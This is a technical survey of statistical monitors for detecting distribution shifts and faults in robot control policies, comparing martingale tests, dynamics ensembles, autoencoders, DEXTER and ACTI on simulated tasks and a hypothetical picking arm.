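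A larger held-back group reduces the problem. If the operator draws repeatedly from the same 30 old images, there is about a one-in-six chance that those images give the network an accuracy of 55 percent or more without any shift. At 55 percent, the limit on false alarms is about 7 percent instead of 1 percent. With 213 images, the number Luo and colleagues held back in one experiment, the same one-in-six chance corresponds to an accuracy of 52 percent or more, and the limit at 52 percent is about 2 percent.

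These figures assume that the network stays fixed. If it also trains on each pair, it can learn that a particular image is old and recognize it the next time. It could then be right almost every time even if the data haven't shifted. The operator can prevent this by never training the network on an image she will use again.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to reuse a reference set and keep an exact limit. They give each episode a score by a fixed rule. The $n$ reference scores divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps, and each new score falls into one of them. When nothing has changed, the probability that new episode number $t$ falls into gap $j$ is

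$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t},$$

where $N_j$ is how many earlier new episodes fell into that gap. With 200 reference episodes, the first new score falls into the top gap with probability 1/201. If three of the first ten do, the probability for the eleventh is 4/211, almost four times as high, because the first three suggest that the top gap covers more of the distribution than expected. Kuang and Xia's score grows only if new episodes fall into certain gaps more often than even this corrected probability predicts.

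They tested it on photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur. With 20 reference images, their test took 28 new images to reach a detection rate of 80 percent, and a conformal test martingale took 176. With 50 reference images, their test took 20 new images and the martingale took 40. The images were independent, so each one corresponds to an episode.

Kuang and Xia also prove that a small reference set limits how well any test of this kind can detect a change, however long it runs. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and their mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 200 reference episodes and a false alarm limit of 1 percent, no test that works for every possible distribution can detect this rise more than 18 percent of the time. Collecting more new episodes makes the estimate of the new mean as precise as needed, but the estimate of the old mean remains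 too uncertain because it is based on only 200 episodes.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, test for a shift by comparing a feature of each new item with its average in a reference set. They can choose a new feature after every item, such as blurriness once the images start to look blurred, as long as they don't use the reference set to choose it. Their limit on false alarms is exact only as the reference set becomes very large, but 30 reference items were enough in their experiments.

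### Changes that come late

The score also falls while there is no shift. With an accuracy of 50 percent, its logarithm drops by 0.12 per episode on average. After 200 normal episodes on the picking arm, or about 67 minutes, the typical score is around 0.00000000004. If the suction cup then wears out and the network's accuracy rises to 80 percent, the alarm takes about 159 episodes instead of 26. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* makes a related criticism of methods designed to match the best constant bet, which it calls a poor target when the shift comes late.

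The operator can solve this by adding a new bet of 1 before every episode. Zhou and colleagues use this method, which statisticians call the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. With the published factors, it becomes

$$R_n=(1+R_{n-1})\times\begin{cases}1.462&\text{if the prediction is right}\\0.538&\text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

starting from $R_0=0$. The score can no longer sink towards zero, but the guarantee is weaker. With a threshold of $C$, the average time to the first false alarm is at least $C$ episodes, so a false alarm will come sooner or later. A threshold of 100 guarantees the picking arm an average of only 33 minutes. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees 56 hours, and at 80 percent accuracy the alarm then takes about 51 episodes, whether the cup wears out on the first day or the tenth. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) cautions that this guarantee covers the first false alarm only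 and doesn't limit how many follow if the operator restarts the monitor.

### Tests on an aircraft and a laboratory robot

Luo and colleagues tested their monitor in a flight simulator, where each episode was one run of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They compared the monitor with two conformal test martingales that ranked each image by its distance from the most similar earlier image. One used the raw images, and the other used features from a pretrained vision network.

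In the first experiment, the reference runs took place in the morning and afternoon, and the new ones in the evening.

| | Luo and colleagues | Conformal, raw images | Conformal, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of episodes until the alarm, day to night | 14.45 | 161.18 | 37.44 |
| Trials without an alarm, day to night | 0 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| False alarms with no shift | 2 of 300 | 2 of 300 | 1 of 300 |

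The average of 14.45 episodes is close to the minimum of 13, so the network averaged fewer than one mistake per trial. The evening began at 5:00 p.m., and the alarm came at 5:12 p.m. on average, well before the point at about 6:20 p.m. after which an aircraft steering by camera consistently failed to stay on the runway. The conformal martingale with learned features also raised its alarm in time, at 5:30 p.m., but the one with raw images took until 7:25 p.m.

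For the comparison of monitors, the aircraft steered by its true position instead of by camera, so it stayed on course. The monitors therefore had to detect the darkness rather than the strange images from an aircraft that had left the runway, which makes the result more convincing as an early warning. But an operator who flies in the evenings would need evening runs in her reference set to avoid an alarm every nightfall.

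The second experiment tested for a change in camera angle, as might happen if someone knocked the camera. The alarm came after 21.8 episodes on average, with no misses in 100 trials. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 83 percent. The reference runs all had the same camera angle, so the network could learn what the shift looked like only after the shift had begun.

Two of the 300 trials without a shift raised false alarms, after 44 and 57 episodes. This rate of 0.67 percent is within the 1 percent limit, but two false alarms would also be consistent with a true rate of 2 percent. The trials were not fully independent because they drew on the same 1,000 simulated runs. Each trial used 200 reference runs and 200 new ones, so pairing every new run with a different reference run would have left none for training. The trials therefore don't show what the false alarm rate would be with that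 pairing.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Luo and colleagues' monitor, which trains a network from scratch, was the fastest method for nine of 15 kinds of damage. But it took 316 images to detect compression, while the conformal martingale with learned features took 36. An operator who expects subtle changes in her images could give the monitor's network learned features too.

In the docking trial with a real robot, the monitor raised its alarm at episode 21, nine episodes before the failure, while neither conformal martingale raised one in time. This was a single sequence of runs, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would give an early warning. The trial also had only 30 reference runs, so pairing each of the 21 new runs with a different reference run would have left nine for training.

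### What one image per episode leaves out

With one random image per run, the aircraft monitor can't detect a change in the length of the runs or the order of events unless the mix of images also changes. If the picking arm starts to move at half speed, for example, every episode takes twice as long, but each arm position still makes up the same share of the images. A random image therefore has the same distribution as before, and the network does no better than chance.

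The operator can fix this by giving the network more information about each episode, such as its length, how it ended, and five images in order. The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the network's inputs, as long as each new episode counts as one prediction. With the length included, the network could recognize nearly every slow episode and trigger an alarm after about 13. She should not make a separate prediction from each image, because one strange episode could make all five predictions correct, and three such episodes could trigger an alarm.

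*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* describes running several monitors at once to find the cause of a shift. One monitor compares camera images, and another compares the aircraft's position and heading relative to the center of the runway. In the simulator, noise in the images triggered the image monitor after 15.5 episodes on average and the position monitor after 26.2. At a new airport, the position monitor was triggered first, after 16.4 episodes on average, and the image monitor after 22.7. Both monitors eventually raise an alarm in either case, so the operator has to infer the cause from which one does so first.

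Finding the right cause made a large difference in these simulations. Noise in the images raised the average squared error of the aircraft's position estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the sensor brought it back to 0.175, but retraining the network with all data weighted equally reduced it only to 0.549. *WATCH* (2025) also combines martingales for diagnosis, adding one for the inputs to help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from a change in how the right answer depends on the inputs. On the picking arm, unfamiliar items would be the first kind of change, and familiar items that have become harder to grip would be the second.

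All of these monitors assume that unchanged episodes are exchangeable, or even independent. An operator can avoid this assumption by testing the data against a forecast. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that gives a range for the probability of each next state. In one example, a robot's intended move should succeed with a probability between 65 and 85 percent. The monitor multiplies its score by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Even at 85 percent, the expected factor is 0.995, so the score doesn't tend to grow unless the true probability lies outside the range. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) applies the same principle to a robot that estimates its own position, because consecutive estimates are too closely related for a batch test. These tests depend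 on the quality of the forecast, since an imprecise model needs wide ranges, which can hide a real change.

### Replaying recorded episodes

Before relying on a monitor, the operator should run it on recorded episodes she did not use to build it. She could divide the picking arm's 200 reference episodes into 50 for training the network, 50 as partners for the comparisons and 100 to replay as if they were new. She then runs the complete monitor on 50 of the last group, in random order, and notes whether it raises an alarm. She has to reset the network to its initial state before each replay, or images from the previous one will affect its output.

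She should then replay the episodes in the order the arm recorded them. If alarms are much more common in this order than in random order, the episodes are not exchangeable, and she may need to compare morning episodes only with other morning episodes.

To measure detection delay, an engineer can follow normal episodes with episodes from an arm with a worn suction cup. She should try this after 10, 50 and 500 normal episodes, because a monitor that detects an early change quickly may be slow to detect a late one. Darkening recorded images is easier than running the arm under a failing lamp, but the arm's recorded movements won't change in response to the darkness. In a real episode, the arm might miss the item and go back for it, which would also change the later images.

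Each replay should use an episode only once, and the replayed episodes must be separate from the reference set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a paper on monitoring text classifiers, measured false alarms by drawing repeatedly from the same 500 scores that formed its reference set. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't show how the monitor behaves on independent data. The paper also doesn't prove that its false-alarm limit holds when the reference set is fixed, so a test on independent data would have been especially useful.

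Replay is good at finding serious errors. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed detectors with a guaranteed average time to a false alarm on real forecasting data, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold it tried. It recommends that anyone who claims such a guarantee also report how many alarms the finished system raises on clean data over its full operating time, and check whether the observations depend on each other.

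A replay can't confirm a limit of 1 percent with only a few hundred episodes, because it would need about 300 independent sequences without a single alarm. At 50 new episodes per sequence, that is 15,000 episodes, not counting their partners. The picking arm could record them in three and a half days working continuously, but an aircraft with one flight a day would take 41 years. Reshuffling the same 100 episodes thousands of times doesn't replace new ones, because if those 100 happen to be unusually uniform, every shuffle will be too. Fresh pairs or Kuang and Xia's correction, whose limits come from a proof, are therefore safer for a small reference set. The operator can still use the replay to check for software mistakes and for episodes that depend on each other.

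## Detecting a change while an episode is running

Step-level detectors score each time step as it happens, so the robot can slow down or stop within the same episode. Monitors that test once per episode are too slow to keep an arm from dropping a bottle.

The simplest of them need no model beyond the policy itself. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, start from the idea that training makes a policy decisive in familiar situations, so an indecisive policy suggests an unfamiliar one. They measure indecision by the entropy of the action probabilities,

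$$H=-\sum_i \pi(a_i\mid s)\ln\pi(a_i\mid s).$$

With four possible actions, a policy that chooses one with probability 0.97 and the others with 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39.

They tested this on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, using policies trained on only four levels each. The AUROC for telling new levels from familiar ones ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. Copies of the same policies saved after just one training update scored between 0.71 and 0.78. A fully trained policy can evidently act decisively in new levels, so the detectors below use a separate model of what normally happens.

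### Predicting the next state

The dynamics ensemble by Haider and colleagues (2023) looks for actions with unexpected results. Mittag and colleagues describe how it works in *OOD-RL-Bench*. Each of $M$ neural networks learns from reference episodes to predict a normal distribution for the next state, given the present state and action. At every time step, each network draws $K$ candidates from its distribution. The score is the squared distance between the real next state and the closest candidate:

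$$z_t=\min_{m\le M,\;k\le K}\bigl\|s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\bigr\|^2.$$

Taking the closest candidate allows for several normal outcomes. Suppose the picking arm's suction reading just after contact is 50 if the cup seals and 10 if it doesn't, with equal probability. A model that predicted only the average, 30, would be wrong by 20 every time. Candidates spread around 30 with a standard deviation of 20 will usually include some near 50 and some near 10, so neither outcome gets a high score. But they will also include some near 30, so the detector would miss a leaky cup that gives a reading of 30, even if no reference episode contains such a reading.

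*Ensemble disagreement*, a related score, measures how much the networks' predictions differ. It doesn't use the real next state, so it can detect unfamiliar situations but not a changed result in a familiar one. If the arm reaches for an ordinary box with a worn suction cup, all the networks predict a firm grip, so the score stays low even when the box falls.

### Rebuilding the next state

Prashant and colleagues use *autoencoders*, networks that compress their input to a few numbers and then rebuild it. Each network rebuilds the next state, with the current state as an extra input. The networks rebuild common transitions well and rare ones badly, so a large error should indicate an unfamiliar transition. They don't need the action as an input because the frozen policy chooses it from the state, but the operator would have to retrain the networks after a policy update.

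The detector has five of these networks. To set its threshold, Prashant and colleagues run them on $M$ more transitions from the training environment and sort the $5M$ errors from lowest to highest. The threshold is the error at position $\delta\times 5M$, and the alarm goes off if all five errors for a new transition are at or above it. With $\delta=0.05$, about 95 percent of normal errors lie above the threshold. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of 95 percent for shifted transitions, and acknowledge that it also causes many false alarms. If the five errors were independent, a normal transition would trigger the alarm with probability $0.95^5$, or 77 percent, compared with 95 percent for a single network.

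The 95 percent guarantee applies to shifted transitions only if the networks reconstruct them no better than normal ones. Calibration cannot test this assumption because it measures only how often errors from normal transitions exceed the threshold. Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to each network separately. Because all five errors have to reach the threshold, the detection rate could be as low as 75 percent.

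Networks can also rebuild unfamiliar data better than familiar data. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show this for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. A model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces also produced plausible versions of photographs of house numbers, and its errors for the two kinds of image overlapped. For an ideal model of the familiar images, the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on familiar ones is

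$$\Delta=(U_{\text{new}}-U_{\text{ref}})+D.$$

Here $U$ is the error that would remain even with an ideal model of the images, and $D$ is the extra error from using a model of the wrong images. $\Delta$ can be negative even though $D$ never is. Suppose a label covers the arm's camera and the images turn an even gray, which is easy to rebuild. If $U$ is 10 for normal images and 2 for gray ones, and $D$ is 5, then $\Delta=-3$, and the gray images are scored as more normal than the normal images. Javid and colleagues add a second score, which measures how strongly the network's inner layers respond to small changes in the input. On their main image benchmark, the combined score raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

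Prashant and colleagues tested their detector on four simulated tasks, each with 1,000 unchanged and 1,000 altered episodes. Its AUROC for altered environments ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for the dynamics ensemble and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER, the detector by Nasvytis and colleagues. Prashant and colleagues claim an advantage of at least 17 percent on a simulated spacecraft landing and 8 percent on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. These figures are relative to the ensemble, but DEXTER did better than the ensemble on both tasks, and the advantage over DEXTER is 16 and 6 percent. When the researchers disturbed the actions at random, DEXTER did better than the autoencoders on three of the four tasks.

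An AUROC of 1 was hardly possible in these tests because the researchers drew each altered setting at random from a range that included the normal value. An episode with a gravity of 10.1 instead of 10 would have counted as altered.

### Changes that no single transition shows

A smudge on a camera lens causes errors that point in the same direction time after time. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier tests neglected such faults, because they used noise that was independent at every time step or changes that stayed constant, such as altered gravity. They imitate a smudge with noise in which each value depends on the previous one:

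$$Y_t=\phi Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is new random noise. With $\phi=0$ the values are unrelated, and with $\phi=0.95$ high values come in long runs. In the tests, every episode had noise from the start. Partway through, the researchers changed its correlation but not its size.

One-step predictions can't reveal a change in how noise is correlated over time. Suppose the noise is normally +1, −1, −1, +1 and becomes +1, +1, +1, +1. In the normal noise, one value doesn't help to predict the next, so a model trained on it always predicts zero. Its error is 1 at every time step, before and after the change. In the simplest test, where the observations were nothing but noise, the dynamics ensemble had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51. DEXTER, whose features cover ten time steps at once and include correlations, scored 0.83 and 0.89. It was also the best detector in 17 of 18 tests that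 added such noise to the observations of simulated robots and other control tasks.

The ensemble was much better than DEXTER at detecting large, sudden faults. For five severe faults on CartPole, the ensemble scored between 0.90 and 1.00, and DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. DEXTER did worse on severe faults than on minor ones, where it scored between 0.72 and 0.76. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the ensemble's lead to DEXTER's need for a longer stretch of data, and suggest combining the two.

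### Comparing forward and backward predictions

A prediction can also be wrong because the moment is hard to predict. An item that lands in the tote can bounce in many ways, and any model of the next state will often miss. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, try to cancel out this difficulty with a second model that works backward. The forward model gives a probability density $q_f$ for the next state, and the backward model gives a density $q_r$ for the state that came before. Their detector, ACTI, starts from the difference

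$$i_t=\ln q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\ln q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

If a bounce is equally hard to predict in both directions, the two logarithms might both be −9, so the difference would be 0. If a fault affects only the forward prediction, they might be −9 and −3, so the difference would be −6.

ACTI then compares the difference with its normal values at the same time step. It uses 20 reference episodes to compute the average $\mu(t)$ and the standard deviation $\sigma(t)$, and calculates

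$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z$. This calibration may make the backward model unnecessary. If items usually bounce at time step 95, the forward model's errors are normally large at that step, and the calibration accounts for this. Mittag and colleagues therefore also built ACTI-Forward, which has the same calibration and averaging but no backward model.

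Calibration by time step works best when episodes reach the same stage at the same time. On the picking arm, some episodes are nearly over at time step 90, while others are on their second grasp. Suppose $i_{90}$ is normally 0 in short episodes and 8 in long ones, with equal numbers of each. Then $\mu(90)$ and $\sigma(90)$ are both 4, and every normal episode gets $z=1$. A fault that raises the value in a short episode from 0 to 8 also gives $z=1$, so ACTI would miss it.

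### What the thresholds limit

In the ACTI study, the alarm threshold for almost every detector is the 95th percentile of its scores in normal episodes. This limits false alarms to about 5 percent of time steps, not of episodes. A normal episode of 200 time steps has ten false alarms on average. If the time steps were independent, only about one such episode in 28,500 would have none, and limiting false alarms to 5 percent of episodes would require a rate of about 0.026 percent per time step. False alarms tend to cluster, as they do with sliding windows, so more episodes have none than this calculation suggests. Even so, the operator would do better to rank each episode by its highest score.

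Frequent false alarms also make detection delays look short. Mittag and colleagues measure the delay from the start of a fault to the first time step with a score above the threshold, whether or not the fault caused that score. A program that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random in 5 percent of time steps would have an average delay of 19 time steps. ACTI's average was 11.1 and the dynamics ensemble's was 12.5. ACTI averages its scores over 20 time steps, so its false alarms come in runs, and chance alone would give it an average delay longer than 19. The published figures don't show how much chance shortened the measured delays.

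A second version of DEXTER, called DEXTER+C, limits false alarms per episode. It adds up how far the scores $A_t$ exceed their normal average $\bar A$:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A).$$

Nasvytis and colleagues choose a threshold for this total that should cause a false alarm in 1 percent of normal episodes. They compute it from the highest total in each of a set of held-back normal episodes. As printed, the algorithm doesn't reset negative totals to zero in this calculation, although the running detector does. Suppose a normal episode has a score 3 below average and then one 5 above. The total peaks at 2 without the reset and at 5 with it. A threshold set without the reset can therefore be too low, and the false alarm rate can exceed 1 percent. The operator should use the same formula to set the threshold and to run the detector. She needs at least 99 held-back episodes to guarantee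 a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent by ranking their highest totals.

### Scores that rise in every episode

Many tests introduce a fault partway through an episode and measure how well a detector separates the time steps after the fault begins from those before it. This favors any score that normally rises during an episode. Suppose a score increases with the temperature of the picking arm's motor, which rises as the arm works. If researchers label the second half of each episode as faulty, the AUROC is 1 even when there is no fault.

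Mittag and colleagues measured this effect in *OOD-RL-Bench* by applying such labels to simulated spacecraft landings without any fault, where the correct AUROC would have been 0.5. The *Lyapunov detector*, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.81. Five of the other seven detectors, including the dynamics ensemble, scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

One correction is to subtract the excess over 0.5 on flights without a fault, but this also penalizes good detectors. A detector that scores 0.65 on those flights would get only 1 − (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.85, even with perfect separation.

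*OOD-RL-Bench* therefore relies mainly on *matched-time* comparison. It pairs each flight that has a fault with a normal flight that has the same random seed, and compares their scores over the same time steps. If the scores rise equally in both flights, the rise doesn't improve the detector's result. With this correction, the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent success came from when the fault began. The dynamics ensemble's average AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

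The correction removes the unfair advantage, but a score that rises during normal episodes can still lower the AUROC. The AUROC compares every faulty score with every normal score from the time steps after the fault begins, not just with the one from the same time step. Suppose the normal scores rise from 1 to 334 over 334 time steps, and a fault adds 10 to each. Every faulty score is higher than the normal score from the same time step, but the AUROC is only 0.53. Subtracting the normal value for each time step first would raise the AUROC to 1. This helps explain why ACTI benefits from calibration by time step.

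Matched-time comparison also changed a conclusion about ACTI. In a pilot with one policy per task and no matching, adding the action to the models' input seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. With matching and ten policies per task, the gain was only 0.01.

### Nine faults in a simulated landing

*OOD-RL-Bench* tests detectors in LunarLander, where a simulated craft with three engines has to land gently between two flags. One frozen policy flies the craft. The detectors learn from 30 normal flights and are tested on 20 flights for each of nine faults. The fault begins at time step 166, and a flight can last up to 500 steps.

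The eight detectors differ in what they treat as unusual. The dynamics ensemble and ensemble disagreement use transitions, while a time-series detector uses features of recent readings, such as their spread. Two detectors measure how unusual a state is, one by its Mahalanobis distance from the average state and the other by the density of reference states around it. The remaining three are an autoencoder, the Lyapunov detector, and CUSUM, which adds up deviations over time.

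The dynamics ensemble had the highest average AUROC over all faults, at 0.874, followed by the time-series detector at 0.839 and the density detector at 0.730. CUSUM averaged 0.495, no better than guessing. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. A delay of 334 time steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its average delay in time steps |
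|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings in the wrong order | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden jump in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings that arrive late | Dynamics ensemble | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Engine command that sticks | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
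| Every movement larger | Dynamics ensemble | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | Dynamics ensemble | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movements that gradually become larger | Dynamics ensemble | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The ensemble's scores separate faulty transitions from normal ones well, but it raises alarms very late because its threshold is the highest score on held-out normal transitions, which faulty transitions rarely exceed. When every movement was larger, the time-series detector had nearly as high an AUROC, 0.899, and raised an alarm after 27 time steps, compared with 297 for the ensemble. For this fault, the time-series detector is the better choice for stopping the craft in time. Lowering the ensemble's threshold would also produce earlier alarms, but more of them would be false.

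The ensemble's AUROC also depends on how large the change is. It was 0.927 when every movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but 0.608 when movements were only 15 percent larger than normal.

Late readings are hard to detect because each is a real reading from up to ten time steps earlier. To catch 95 percent of the affected time steps, the best detector would have to flag 85 percent of the normal ones too. But the researchers added this fault to recordings of normal flights, so the policy never reacted to it. A real robot might overcorrect, which could make the fault easier to detect. The same limitation applies to the other four faults in the readings, but not to the sticking command and the changed movements, which the researchers applied during the flight.

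The low score for the main-engine fault may be partly due to the labels. Every time step after the fault begins counts as faulty, even when the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. If the main engine fired in 30 percent of these time steps, a detector that perfectly separated those steps from normal ones and did no better than chance on the rest would have an AUROC of only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. In the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues excluded this fault on LunarLander because the action that triggers it was too rare or too common for at least one policy.

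The density detector succeeds with sticking commands because it detects that the craft has reached unusual positions. Strong wind would also push the craft into unusual positions, so a detection doesn't identify the cause. Despite its AUROC of 0.919, the detector would have to flag half of the normal time steps to recognize 95 percent of the faulty ones.

### When a landing ends early

*OOD-RL-Bench* treats every trajectory as having the same length, but a LunarLander episode can end before time step 500 if the craft lands or crashes. The paper doesn't explain how it handles the remaining time steps. If the program starts a new episode, time step 300 could be the final approach in the normal flight and the beginning of another descent in the faulty one. If the program repeats the last state, a crash at time step 200 adds 300 nearly identical scores. If it leaves out time steps that only one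 of the two flights reached, a fault that makes the craft crash quickly contributes very little data.

Even when both flights are in the air, the same time step can fall at different stages of each. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge this and deliberately count a fault's later consequences as part of what a detector can find. That is reasonable for an alarm, but it doesn't show whether the detector recognized the fault itself. An operator who tests a detector on the picking arm should compare scores only while both episodes are running, and count early endings separately.

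### Six simulated tasks instead of one

Testing one policy on one simulated task can reveal that a detector misses a certain fault or that a scoring method overstates the detector's performance, but not which detector would work best on another machine. The 20 flights per fault also aren't fully independent, because they share a policy and the same trained detectors.

The ACTI study improves on this with ten policies for each of six simulated tasks. The tasks are LunarLander, HalfCheetah, Acrobot (a swinging two-part pendulum), Ant (a four-legged robot), Humanoid (a walking figure) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The researchers set the severity of each fault before they ran any detector, so they could not choose levels that favored ACTI. Only four faults passed their checks on all six tasks: noise, missing readings, a sudden jump and a sticking command.

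Across these faults, ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the 15 detectors, at 0.958. The dynamics ensemble scored 0.917, DEXTER 0.905 and the Lyapunov detector 0.630. ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and the ensemble 0.827.

The backward model didn't improve these results. ACTI-Forward's AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that could be due to chance. It also raised alarms 2.2 time steps earlier and had a slightly but significantly higher AUPRC, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty time steps detected. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward.

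Averaging the scores raised the AUROC much more than calibrating them by time step did. At medium severity, averaging over 20 time steps instead of using single scores raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 time steps. Calibration by time step added only 0.009 to the AUROC but shortened the delay by 16 time steps.

The rankings changed from task to task. The time-series detector scored 0.913 on LunarLander but only 0.698 on Acrobot. Results from different studies are even harder to compare. DEXTER scored 0.907 on LunarLander in the ACTI study but 0.657 in tests by Prashant and colleagues, who changed gravity and wind and disturbed the actions instead of the readings.

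A detector can also be too slow to use. The picking arm has 100 milliseconds for each time step. ACTI typically scores a time step in less than two microseconds, and the dynamics ensemble takes about 0.2 milliseconds. DEXTER typically takes 18 milliseconds, but it took 117 on Breakout, where each observation had 128 numbers. It would be too slow for the arm if the arm's observations were that large.

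### Testing a detector on a physical robot

The experiments with DEXTER, ACTI, the autoencoders and *OOD-RL-Bench* all use simulated tasks. Mittag and colleagues caution that their six tasks don't capture real sensor noise, worn hardware or several faults at once, and that every fault begins at a time set in advance. On a real robot, nobody can repeat an episode with the same random events but without the fault, so the exact matching in these tests isn't possible.

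The picking arm's operator can approximate it. She could fit a valve that lets some air into the vacuum hose, then run 40 episodes with similar items and open the valve in a random half of them. She should vary the stage at which it opens, such as the reach, the grasp or the carry. For each faulty episode, she compares the scores after the valve opens with scores from normal episodes at the same stage. She should also record whether an alarm comes before the item falls, since a high AUROC is of little use if the item falls first.

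Twenty normal episodes are too few to measure the false alarm rate. Even if only one of them triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 22 percent. Replaying unused reference episodes gives a better estimate.
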